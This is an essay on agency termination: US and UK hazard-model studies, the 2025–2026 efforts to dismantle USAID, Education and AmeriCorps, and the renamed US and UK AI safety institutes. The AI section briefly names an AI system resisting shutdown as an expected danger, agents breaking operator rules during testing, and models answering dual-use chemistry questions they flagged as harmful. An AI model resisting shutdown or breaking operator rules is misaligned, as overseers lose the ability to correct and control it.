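The hazard falls much more on the left side of the U than it rises on the right. The article's coefficients imply that the hazard was about 5.5 times as high with 47 agencies as with 66, but only about 1.5 times as high with 75 as with 66. Crowding therefore doesn't explain the larger effect, which may instead reflect something about the earlier decades, when there were generally fewer agencies. The evidence for the upturn is also weaker than the article indicates. The article marks the coefficient that produces the upturn as significant at the 5% level, but the coefficient is only 1.8 times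 its standard error, and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96.

Agencies founded when many others already existed also faced a higher hazard of termination throughout their lives. Twenty more agencies at the time of founding raised the hazard by roughly half. Competition could explain this, since a new agency with many rivals may start with less money and fewer allies.

van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also found that crowding was dangerous mainly after the president who had created the agency left office. In that model, an increase from 70 to 75 agencies made the hazard 23 times as high. Their simpler model implies an increase of only about 36% for the same change, even though the founding president had already left in 88% of the yearly records. The two models should not differ this much, and the 23-fold figure is too unstable to rely on. The more modest suggestion, that agencies lose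 some protection when their founder leaves, also fits Lewis's results, although he attributed the danger to a change of party.

### Four agencies that Congress tried to abolish

Counts of this kind can't show why some agencies survive when Congress seriously tries to close them. Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, compared four agencies that Congress targeted in the 1980s or 1990s. Congress eliminated the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline fares and routes, the Interstate Commerce Commission, and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts, which gives grants to artists and arts organizations, survived.

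Shockley attributes the difference to the policy network around each agency, meaning the institutions and organizations with a stake in its work and the ties between them. An active network can quickly produce political support when Congress threatens the agency. For example, the arts endowment funds arts organizations and state arts councils across the country, and they have reason to contact their own members of Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress, so it had few outside clients who would lose anything directly if it closed.

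The two regulators fit the network account less well. Most large airlines opposed deregulation in the 1970s, so the Civil Aeronautics Board had powerful allies with much to lose. Congress still passed the law in 1978 that removed the board's control of fares and routes and set a date for abolishing it. A supporter of the network account could reply that the airlines were divided, since United favored deregulation. But if a network counts as weak whenever it loses, no case could disprove the account, which is also the problem with Kaufman's idea about adaptability.

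Only one of the four agencies survived, so many other explanations fit equally well. The arts endowment was the only one that mainly gave out grants. It was also the only one whose critics Congress could appease by shrinking it, and Congress cut its budget by almost 40% for 1996. Congress had already removed much of the two regulators' work through deregulation. The Bureau of Mines also weakens the original explanation, because it closed in the same period despite having allies in both parties.

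The network account is most plausible as an explanation of how much resistance Congress meets, and therefore which agencies it spares when it has many to choose from, as it did in 1995 and 1996. Shockley describes the closures of those years as the largest contraction of federal agencies and programs that did not immediately follow a war. They included the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that studied how agencies could improve their procedures. The conference lost its funding in 1995, but Congress never repealed the law that created it, and it reopened in 2010. Its return is an exception to Carpenter and Lewis's view that it is virtually impossible to recreate the same agency.

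### British ministers and their agencies

The British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and faces no separately elected president, so it can close most public bodies. A minister can often close an executive agency without legislation. Executive agencies are units of a department that deliver a service, such as issuing driving licenses, and have their own chief executive and published performance targets.

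James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied the survival of British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. The agencies' targets provided a regular measure of each agency's performance, which Carpenter and Lewis had lacked. If politicians close agencies because they learn that the agencies perform badly, those that miss their targets should be more likely to be closed.

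British ministers tended to terminate executive agencies that previous ministers had created, apparently to make their own mark. This tendency was stronger when an agency received a lot of media attention. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget had some protection.

The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. This fits the finding on targets. If ministers had been closing the worst performers, the replacements should have looked better on average, if only because some of the old agencies would have had an unlucky year. Ministers therefore have little reason to expect better service from a new agency, although a replacement may serve other purposes, such as bringing a policy closer to their views.

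Like Kasdin and McCann's results for American program ratings, these results are evidence against learning from formal targets. The finding on media attention is consistent with learning from public failures, because heavy coverage may be partly a sign that something has gone wrong. To test this, a researcher would need to know whether the coverage was critical.

Changes of minister also put agencies at risk of termination more often than changes of governing party do. Labour governed from 1997 to 2010, but many departments had several ministers in those years. An agency that a Labour minister created in 1998 could come under another Labour minister with different priorities long before the Conservatives returned to power.

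### Public bodies at arm's length

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 other British bodies from 1985 to 2008. They excluded executive agencies and looked at bodies meant to have some independence from ministers, such as regulators, grant-giving councils and expert committees. They counted 420 terminations (58% of the bodies) in 5,713 yearly records, or about 7.4% a year. Lewis found almost the same share terminated, but over 52 years rather than 23. At a steady 7.4% a year, half of a group of bodies would be terminated in about nine years.

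Some of this high rate comes from Greasley and Hanretty's broad definition of termination. They count mergers, name changes and departures from the public sector as terminations, because any of these can make outsiders reconsider what to expect from a body. The Eastern Electricity Board plc, for example, was a public company for one year before the government privatized it, and it counts as terminated even though the business continued. When the Horticultural Development Council took over the work of the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003, the smaller council counted as terminated and the larger one as surviving.

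Greasley and Hanretty expected regulators to last longest. A company deciding whether to build a water treatment plant has to trust that the government won't change the rules once the company has spent the money. An independent regulator makes that promise more believable, but not if ministers can easily abolish the regulator. A government that closes a regulator therefore loses some of the trust it created the regulator to gain.

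Regulators had about half the hazard of bodies that represented consumers or other groups, with a 95% interval for the hazard ratio of 0.34 to 0.75. (The article prints 0.10 to 0.91 because it applies the coefficient's margin of error directly to the hazard ratio.) Bodies that gave expert advice had a ratio of 0.76, with an interval that just reaches 1. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the data do not clearly show that regulators were safer than expert bodies.

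Bodies with executive functions and departments without a minister had about half the hazard of termination of advisory bodies. The executive bodies and departments are usually larger and have their own staff, so they cost more to close. Greasley and Hanretty had no reliable figures for staff or spending, so they could not separate the effect of legal form from that of size.

They were surprised to find that a body was no more likely to be closed when the government's position on a left-right scale had moved away from that of its founders (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.89 to 1.12). They suggest that British bodies may adjust to new governments well enough to avoid closure, or that each party may avoid closing bodies because it expects the other to retaliate later.

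But the party in power changed only once in those 23 years, in 1997. The measure of a government's position also comes from its budget speeches, which contain little about how it wants to regulate broadcasting or run a lottery. In 1998, for instance, the new Labour government decided to replace the Office of the National Lottery. A parliamentary committee had criticized the office's director, who then resigned after a libel case between two companies that had competed for the lottery license. Labour also wanted a stronger regulator. Both failure and a change of government contributed to the decision, but a score for economic policy would capture neither very well.

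The government's current position did affect the hazard. At average levels of debt, the hazard was about 19% higher under a government one standard deviation further to the right. Left-wing governments reacted more strongly to high debt, and at the highest levels the hazard was greater under them than under right-wing governments. The result for founders' distance is also compatible with the one for ministers, because a minister may want to replace a predecessor's agency even when both belong to the same party.

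### The reorganization of 2010

In October 2010, Britain's new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats announced a large cut in the number of public bodies, which newspapers called the "bonfire of the quangos". A quango is a public body that works at some distance from ministers. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, examined which bodies the government had chosen for abolition or merger. Advisory bodies were five times as likely to be chosen as other types. A body's age also mattered, but political turnover had no significant effect.

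Advisory bodies are easy to close when a government wants to announce many closures. They rarely have a separate budget and often have few staff, so closing one neither costs nor saves much money. The number of closures is therefore a poor guide to how much the government has shrunk.

O'Leary classifies bodies only by whether they were on the list for abolition or merger. The announcement itself made finer distinctions. Of 901 bodies under review, the government planned to end the public-body status of 192, merge 118, substantially reform 171 and keep 380 as they were, and it had not decided about the other 40. O'Leary's rule would group the 171 bodies to be reformed with the 380 to be left alone. Excluding the 40 undecided bodies, 36% would count as terminated under this rule. The share would be 22% if mergers counted as survival, and 56% if mergers and substantial reforms both counted as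 termination.

The government also did not close every body on the list. It planned to abolish the Youth Justice Board, which oversees how the courts and prisons in England and Wales treat young offenders, but dropped the plan in 2011 after opposition in the House of Lords.

An agency can survive but lose some of its functions, as the Food Standards Agency did. Labour created it in 2000, after a series of food scares, to take food safety away from a ministry that also promoted farming. According to press reports after the 2010 election, the coalition considered abolishing it. The agency survived and kept its responsibility for food safety, but ministers took back food labeling and the job of checking that food is what its label claims. Greasley and Hanretty report that the National Audit Office linked these changes to the later scandal over horse meat in ready meals sold as beef.

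## The attempts to close US agencies in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. In Lewis's count of postwar agencies, those that Democrats had founded while holding both the presidency and Congress were most at risk of termination when Republicans held both. Within weeks the administration began dismantling several such agencies, mostly without first asking Congress to change the law. Much of the pressure came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was not a real department but a cost-cutting team led in practice by Elon Musk.

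The administration chose which agencies to target, so what happened to them is weak evidence of an ordinary agency's yearly risk of termination. It is better evidence of what a president can do to an agency that Congress has not abolished.

### The US Agency for International Development

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American development and humanitarian aid. The secretary of state set it up in 1961 under an executive order, and a 1998 law made it an independent establishment. The same law let the president reorganize it, but that power expired in 1999 and Congress has not renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

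In January 2025 Trump ordered a 90-day pause in development aid while officials reviewed it. On March 10 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of 83% of USAID's programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Later that month employees learned in a memo that the State Department would "retire USAID's independent operation" and eliminate every position that the law did not require, according to ABC News' *After months of cuts, State Department says it's officially shuttering USAID*. On July 1 the agency stopped running aid programs.

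Accounts differ widely on how many people worked there. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure*, a newsletter analysis from February 2026, gives 4,700 employees. Kenny and Collinson's *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (2026) gives 10,000, and the House Oversight Democrats give 16,000. The higher figures may include staff hired abroad or on contract. All three report that nearly everyone was dismissed or put on leave.

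The cancellations went further than Rubio had announced. By March 2026 USAID had terminated about 6,780 of 7,510 awards, or 90%, according to a Government Accountability Office audit summarized in Legis1's *State Department Lacks Data On Decision Process For USAID Programs* (2026). The State Department manages the active awards, worth about $52.1 billion. If these are the roughly 730 that remain, they average about $71 million each, compared with $12 million for those terminated. The dollar totals behind these averages may not measure quite the same thing, but the share of money that remained was probably much larger than the share of awards.

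Congress helped to cut foreign aid but refused to close USAID. Trump asked it to cancel $8.3 billion in foreign aid, and in July 2025 it passed a Rescissions Act, a law that takes back money already approved. He then withheld about $5 billion more through a "pocket rescission", a request made so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to answer. Congress refused when officials asked it to eliminate USAID altogether (ProPublica, *Huge grab of power*, 2026). It approved $50 billion in foreign aid for 2026, 16% less than in 2025 (KIOS, *Congress passes $50 billion foreign aid bill, despite Trump's cuts in 2025*, 2026).

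Trump signed the bill, but USAID did not resume work. ProPublica found in June 2026 that officials had delayed spending on global health and labeled humanitarian money "unallocated", so the White House budget office had to approve each use.

The State Department has built replacements for parts of USAID. In March 2026 it opened a bureau for disaster and humanitarian response. Mediafax's *Reforma ajutorului extern. SUA înființează Biroul pentru Dezastre și Răspuns Umanitar*, which draws on a Reuters story, reports that the bureau has about 200 staff and $5.4 billion a year, whereas USAID had managed about $40 billion. Kenny and Collinson call the result "an aid program without an aid agency". They wrote in August 2026 that USAID was unlikely to return in any similar form, although its legal structure remained and several lawsuits over its closure were unresolved.

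### The Department of Education

In March 2025, Trump ordered the secretary of education to work toward closing her department as far as the law allowed. By the end of that month, the department had cut at least 1,579 of its 3,902 employees, or 40%, according to an inspector general's report covered by K-12 Dive. The cuts eliminated units within 15 of its 17 offices, including some units that appeared to be doing work required by law.

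District judge Myong Joun and an appeals court blocked layoffs at the Department of Education, but the Supreme Court let them proceed while the case continued and gave no reasons. In February 2026 Joun was still gathering evidence on whether the executive was carrying out ordinary layoffs, as it is allowed to, or unlawfully trying to abolish the department.

The administration has since moved much of the Education Department's work to other agencies. Higher Ed Dive's *Bipartisan House bill aims to stop outsourcing of some Education Department offices* reports 14 agreements with six agencies. Under these agreements, the department keeps legal responsibility, and the other agency manages grants or gives technical help. In June 2026 the administration announced that it would also move oversight of special education and civil rights, according to ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's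 dismantling* (2026).

Hazel O'Leary expected the Department of Energy's programs to continue without it. At Education, the programs are leaving while the department still exists.

The transfers have been hard to complete. NPR's *The Education Dept. hasn't been dismantled. It's become more inefficient, staff say* (2026), which relied on five unnamed employees, reports that the department twice tried to pay large grants through the Labor Department's systems and stopped both times after states objected. The grants included Title I, which sends about $18.4 billion a year to schools with many low-income students. The department planned to make the October 2026 payment through its own system. The employees may not be representative, but if the department still needs its old payment system, it has not yet handed over the program.

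Congress did not cut the department's funding for 2026. Members of both parties have introduced bills to block the transfer of four offices, while House Republicans have a package of ten bills that would write transfers into law. Each proposal has passed a committee in one chamber.

An office can also stay open but do very little. The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights resolved only 1% of its cases in 2025, according to a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited in Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department faces management challenges from recent changes, watchdog says*. Sanders opposes the cuts, so the figure deserves some caution. The department says its reorganization does not affect the functions the law requires.

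### AmeriCorps

AmeriCorps pays for people to do community service, such as tutoring or cleaning up after disasters. A 1993 law established the corporation that runs it. In April 2025, under an executive order on cutting the federal workforce, the agency put almost 85% of its staff on leave and sent layoff notices to 322 of them. It also cancelled 1,031 grants worth $397 million and suspended more than 30,000 members, according to AmeriCorps OIG's *Review of National Service Trust* (2026), a report by the agency's inspector general. (Grantees had already spent some of the $397 million.)

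Someone classifying AmeriCorps at the end of that month could reasonably have called it terminated de facto. But states sued, and a court made the administration reinstate nearly $400 million in programs. In August the agency brought back more than 300 employees under another court order.

AmeriCorps recovered unevenly. The office that pays education awards to members fell from 17 employees to five, then returned to 16 by June 2026. The office that checks how grantees spend their money fell from 20 employees to one. A year later, *AmeriCorps’ Office of Monitoring* (AmeriCorps OIG, 2026) found four employees doing that work. In the National Civilian Community Corps, a residential program for young adults, 745 members went home in April 2025. The agency brought back 7% of them after the litigation (AmeriCorps OIG, 2026).

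The attempt also cost money. The education fund paid more than $23.8 million in awards for hours that members had not served, because the agency had sent them home and then had to credit them with the time. The inspector general estimated the fund's possible savings at $4.3 million. These figures exclude savings elsewhere in the agency, so they don't show whether the attempt lost money overall.

Trump asked Congress to give AmeriCorps no money for 2026, but Congress approved $1.25 billion. That is close to the previous year's budget. The inspector general reported that $855 million in grants made up 72% of that budget, which implies a total of about $1.2 billion. For 2027, the White House requested about $108 million to shut the agency down, according to Voices for Service's *White House Releases FY27 Budget Request*.

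On September 10, 2026, the administration settled with a coalition of 23 attorneys general and two governors over AmeriCorps. Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Stops Trump Administration from Gutting AmeriCorps Again*, lists the terms for Oregon's Department of Justice, whose attorney general was in the coalition. They include 30 days' notice of major changes and a promise not to cancel grants en masse this year. The Times Leader's *Pennsylvania Roundup* describes a weaker commitment, in which AmeriCorps "does not anticipate" mass cancellations or new mass layoffs during fiscal year 2026, which ended 20 days after the agreement.

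### Voice of America and the humanities endowment

The US Agency for Global Media oversees Voice of America and other government-funded broadcasters. In March 2025 Trump ordered that it "be eliminated to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law". Its leaders put 1,042 Voice of America employees on paid leave, and the broadcaster went from 49 language services to six by early 2026, according to NPR's *Judge orders 1,000 Voice of America staffers back to work* (2026).

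In March 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the attempt to close Voice of America was unlawful and ordered its employees back to work. He had already found that Kari Lake, who ran the agency, had no legal right to the powers she was using. In the second ruling, he faulted her for ignoring what Congress intended when it funded the broadcasts. The order did not cover contractors, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge restores Voice of America’s broadcast operations*. Congress had approved $653 million for the parent agency that year, although Trump had requested nothing.

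DOGE also wanted the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and education, to cut as much as 80% of its staff and cancel every grant made under President Biden. DOGE put the whole staff of the Institute of Museum and Library Services on leave. According to Wake Up To Politics, judges restored both agencies' grants, and Congress refused to eliminate either agency. The endowment's recovery is less certain than that of AmeriCorps because the restored grants don't show how far the endowment rebuilt its staff.

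### What Congress agreed to close

Trump's budget request for 2026 proposed eliminating 46 programs, including whole agencies. Wake Up To Politics compared the request with the spending laws and found that Congress had rejected 44 of the eliminations. In most cases, funding stayed close to its earlier level.

One exception was the Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation, which had largely finished its work and was already winding down. The other was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which helped fund public television and radio. It closed after the Rescissions Act took away $1.1 billion of its funding, although Congress had not repealed the law that authorized it.

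The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. This protects it from a hostile Congress, but the bureau has to request the money, and under Trump it stopped doing so after courts had obstructed plans to lay off nearly all its staff. A judge ruled that this was an illegal attempt to shut the bureau down, and in January 2026 its director, Russell Vought, requested $145 million. Lewis found that agencies exempt from the president's budget review lasted longer. But that kind of independence is less useful when the president's appointee decides whether to request the agency's money.

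The table shows the latest status of six of these bodies. The evidence is from February 2026 for the humanities endowment and the public broadcasting corporation, and from March for the broadcasting agency.

| Body | Outcome of the 2026 budget | Latest state | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | Congress refused closure and approved $50 billion for foreign aid as a whole | No aid operations since July 2025 | Terminated de facto, remaining programs transferred |
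| Department of Education | No cut | Staff down 40% by March 2025, much of its work moving to other agencies | Reduced, partly transferred |
| AmeriCorps | $1.25 billion | Operating, with some offices still short of staff | Largely restored |
| National Endowment for the Humanities | Congress refused elimination | Grants restored, staffing unclear | Partly restored |
| US Agency for Global Media | $653 million | Court ordered Voice of America staff back | Reduced, restoration ordered |
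| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | No money | Closed | Terminated de facto |

### Zero terminations or five

The number of terminations among these six bodies depends almost entirely on the rule for what counts as a termination. The next table lists the rules from strictest to loosest.

| What counts as termination | Bodies added | Total out of six |
|---|---|---:|
| Congress repeals the law behind the body | None | 0 |
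| The body loses its funding and closes | Corporation for Public Broadcasting | 1 |
| The body stops operating but remains in law | USAID | 2 |
| Other agencies take over much of its work | Department of Education | 3 |
| The body is disabled for months, even if a court later restores it | AmeriCorps, US Agency for Global Media | 5 |

Carpenter and Lewis would probably count none of these agencies as terminated, because they looked for legal termination. Lewis would probably also have left out the broadcasting corporation because it is a quasi-official body. USAID has ended by Kaufman's test, because the boundary around its people is gone. It could also count as terminated under Lewis's original rule, because its remaining work has a new name, a new location and a narrower purpose, but only if the coder ignores the 1998 law.

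Whether an agency counts as terminated also depends on when researchers check. AmeriCorps was barely functioning in May 2025 but was running most of its programs a year later. A hazard model normally counts each agency as ending only once, then drops it from the data. This suits an agency that Congress has abolished, but it would misrepresent one that courts restart after four months. To study de facto termination, researchers would need regular records of staff and activity, and a model that allows agencies to recover.

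### Turnover, unified government and statute

Five of the six bodies were created when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, while the broadcasting agency's origins are more complicated. The episode therefore fits Lewis's finding that a complete switch of party control endangers agencies. But all five had survived earlier switches, when Republicans held the presidency and Congress from 2003 to 2006 and again in 2017 and 2018, during Trump's first term. Turnover can explain why these agencies had opponents in power, but not why they were hit so much harder this time. The main difference was that the president acted before Congress did.

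Unified government helped the president less than the earlier studies might suggest. One reason is that most spending bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans needed Democratic support. A rescission bill requested by the president needs only a simple majority, and Republicans used one to cut foreign aid and public broadcasting on their own. Most of the president's targets kept their money in the spending bills that required bargaining with Democrats. A measure that records only which party holds each chamber does not capture this difference.

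Some Republicans also wanted to keep the programs. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, praised the foreign aid package. But a bipartisan vote on a large spending bill doesn't show how many members would have defended each agency on its own.

In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were less likely to be terminated than others. He classified agencies by how they were created, so USAID would count as created by executive action, even though a law confirmed it 37 years later. The working agency that was dismantled most thoroughly would therefore belong to the more vulnerable group, though this is a single case and may be a coincidence.

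Statutes helped in court because judges compared what officials had done with what Congress had told the agency to do. Continued funding strengthened the employees' argument. Plaintiffs in the Voice of America case cited the new appropriations as evidence that closing the agency went against Congress's wishes. This protection works slowly, however, and Voice of America's staff waited a year for the order that sent them back to work.

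USAID may have fared worse than AmeriCorps partly because of speed and partly because of who lost money. AmeriCorps pays for services in American communities, and state governments sued to defend them. Most of the people who depended on USAID live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. This difference fits Shockley's account of policy networks, though American contractors and charities also had a strong interest in USAID's survival.

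The timing of the closures favors the coalition explanation over learning from failures. Officials accused USAID of waste and fraud, but they paused its aid before the planned review of it. A politician in Carpenter and Lewis's model would have waited for the evidence. The president may have thought he had seen enough evidence during his first term, but the closures came soon after an election, as we would expect if a change of coalition caused them.

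### Is de facto termination still rare?

Carpenter and Lewis counted only legal terminations, partly because they expected deep cuts to end in formal abolition. USAID is a strong counterexample so far. By October 2026 it had done no aid work for 15 months, and during that time Congress had considered abolishing it and declined.

USAID kept its legal authorization, and Congress kept funding foreign aid, but the agency's staff were gone. This is almost the reverse of what happened to the Renegotiation Board, which continued to exist after its authorization expired.

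Carpenter and Lewis's other assumption, that de facto termination is rare, is harder to judge. Two of the six bodies ended de facto and at least two more came close for a time, but these were among the administration's main targets, and the federal government has hundreds of agencies. One presidency also can't show how often de facto termination happened in the postwar decades, when the assumption may have been sound. A count of legal terminations that covered 2025 would leave out USAID but include a relocation office that had nearly finished its work.

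The closures give some support to another part of Carpenter and Lewis's theory, that closing an agency has a short-term cost. In April 2026 the administration notified Congress that it might spend as much as $19 billion to close out about 5,600 terminated aid awards, according to a letter from Senator Jeanne Shaheen in EIN Presswire's *Ranking Member Shaheen Presses State Department Officials to Provide Transparency*. Shaheen opposed the closure and was trying to block the spending. Some of that money may pay for work done before the awards ended, so $19 billion is an upper limit on the cost of stopping. But the cost did not delay the administration, which either accepted it or learned of it later.

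### Two readings of the episode

Wake Up To Politics treats the closures as mostly a failure. In its account, agencies are resilient because a president needs Congress to end one for good, and the closures that lasted are those that Congress supported. The record for AmeriCorps and the 44 rejected eliminations fit this account well. So does a ruling by Judge Indira Talwani, reported in Larson's *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*, that the government may not cancel existing grants merely because its priorities have changed.

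The newsletter's explanation fits USAID less well. It attributes the shutdown's success to the Rescissions Act, but Congress passed the act in July 2025, after officials had cancelled most of the awards and the agency had stopped running aid programs. The act may have made the closure harder to reverse, but it can't have caused it. Congress later voted for a large aid budget and kept the agency in law, but this did not bring the agency back.

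These cases only partly support the opposite view, that a determined president can close almost any agency, whatever the law says, because staff and contracts disappear faster than courts can act. USAID fits this view, and the Education Department may eventually fit it too. Talwani's ruling also leaves a president free to set new priorities before awarding the next round of grants, so a program can change a great deal once its existing grants run out. But AmeriCorps is evidence against this view, because the administration had the same powers and a similar plan there and still had to restore most of what it had cut.

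The evidence suggests that a president can quickly stop an agency's work without Congress, but whether the work resumes depends on how soon a court intervenes and whether officials then spend the money Congress approves.

The surviving laws would make it easier for a later president to rebuild the agencies. Wake Up To Politics argues that where Congress has kept an agency's authority and funding, a new administration can hire the workforce back. The Administrative Conference of the United States reopened that way in 2010, but it was a small office. USAID would need thousands of people who have run projects abroad, and many of those it dismissed will have found other work.

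## The US and UK AI safety institutes after their 2025 renaming

In November 2023 the American and British governments each announced an AI safety institute, a small office that tests advanced AI models for dangers such as giving useful help to someone building a weapon. Neither government passed a law to create its institute. Both institutes later came under a new governing party, and both were renamed in 2025 to remove the word "safety". Unlike USAID or AmeriCorps, neither faced an announced plan to close it. The changes were also milder than those to the invented dam office, because each institute stayed in the same department while its name and some of its tasks changed.

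### An institute founded on an executive order

In late October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department several responsibilities for AI. The department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards (*At the Direction of President Biden*). It later named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and said the institute's purpose was to support the department's work under the order (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In May 2024 the department published a strategy for the institute and a plan for a global network of similar bodies (*U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

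By Kaufman's reasoning, a body with this origin should be easy to close. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. Although the order had prompted the institute's creation, a commerce secretary could keep such a unit inside NIST without it. Congress was also funding the institute. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026.

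### The task list of June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The table compares the tasks in that statement with those that the law firm Akin Gump listed in its short summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), when Biden's administration announced the institute.

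| Task | Listed in 2023 | Listed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing standards and guidelines for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the risks of advanced models | Yes | Yes, especially risks to national security |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | No |
| Reducing algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Making AI protect privacy | Yes | No |
| Comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries | No | Yes |
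| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No | Yes |
| Opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology | No | Yes |

The center kept its work on weapons. According to the statement, "CAISI will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that researchers expect but have not yet observed, such as an AI system that resists being shut down. Lutnick did not define the word, so its effect depended on what the center later tested.

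The center was still testing models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology in March 2026, according to a presentation it cited as NIST (2026). It led a taskforce on AI and national security whose members included the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Agreements with three leading AI companies gave it access to models before release. It also had agreements with outside research groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

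The center's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has lasted through every change of name. It began in February 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. The partners' first test came out in October 2026 and covers chemistry, which the government chose as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 advanced models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

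Some of the tasks that CAISI lost also continued elsewhere in NIST. The same presentation describes a program for judging tools that detect deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), which is close to the original task of authenticating AI-generated content. It mentions no successor to the work on algorithmic discrimination, and the administration told NIST in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidelines on managing AI risks.

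### Ten million dollars and three directors

CAISI is tiny by federal standards. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the center's funding to about $15 million.

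The think tank Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs the center about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A budget of $10 million would therefore pay for 28 such employees, with nothing left for computing power. The think tank also estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a basic version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. Although the administration had narrowed the center's mission, the White House asked to increase its funding to $27 million for fiscal 2027.

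CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

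### Testing without publishing

In June 2026 CAISI lost some of its independence in two ways. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be for the process to cover it. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

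Three months earlier, the NSA and CISA had been members of the taskforce CAISI led. The order gave them a leading role in one of CAISI's main subjects. But the benchmarking Budd describes covers cyber capabilities, not chemistry or biology, where CAISI's role seems to have changed less.

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models, the most capable ones. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again where possible. He argued that its public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, other members of Congress began asking about the halt.

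The halt was only partial, so the Associated Press's statement that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is too broad. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the newspaper report. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, since a public list of their weaknesses helps American competitors. In October the center published guidance with the NSA and CISA on what developers should do when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance contains ten voluntary practices, from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government.

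It is harder to tell whether anyone in government acts on the center's tests. Transformer reported in July that CAISI had tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration imposed export controls on two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable. But the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Transformer concluded that CAISI "has been sidelined", though it was not under threat. No AI company or federal agency is legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

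CAISI does not fit the definition of de facto termination, because it has staff and funding and is still testing models. It has lost part of its permission to tell the public what it finds, which is a serious loss because its main power is information. But it can still share its findings privately with companies and other agencies.

### The bills to put CAISI into law

A future commerce secretary could close CAISI without Congress's approval, so its supporters want it written into law. In February 2026 Senator Todd Young introduced S. 3952, which would create a NIST center with nearly the same name and set up a program for testing AI across several agencies. The bill had made no further progress, according to a summary on the unofficial site congress.wiki.

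A House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would go further by putting CAISI into law and authorizing $20 million a year for it. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

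Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right figure was, according to FedScoop. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal: a House rule that stops a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The bill would authorize less than the $27 million the president had requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

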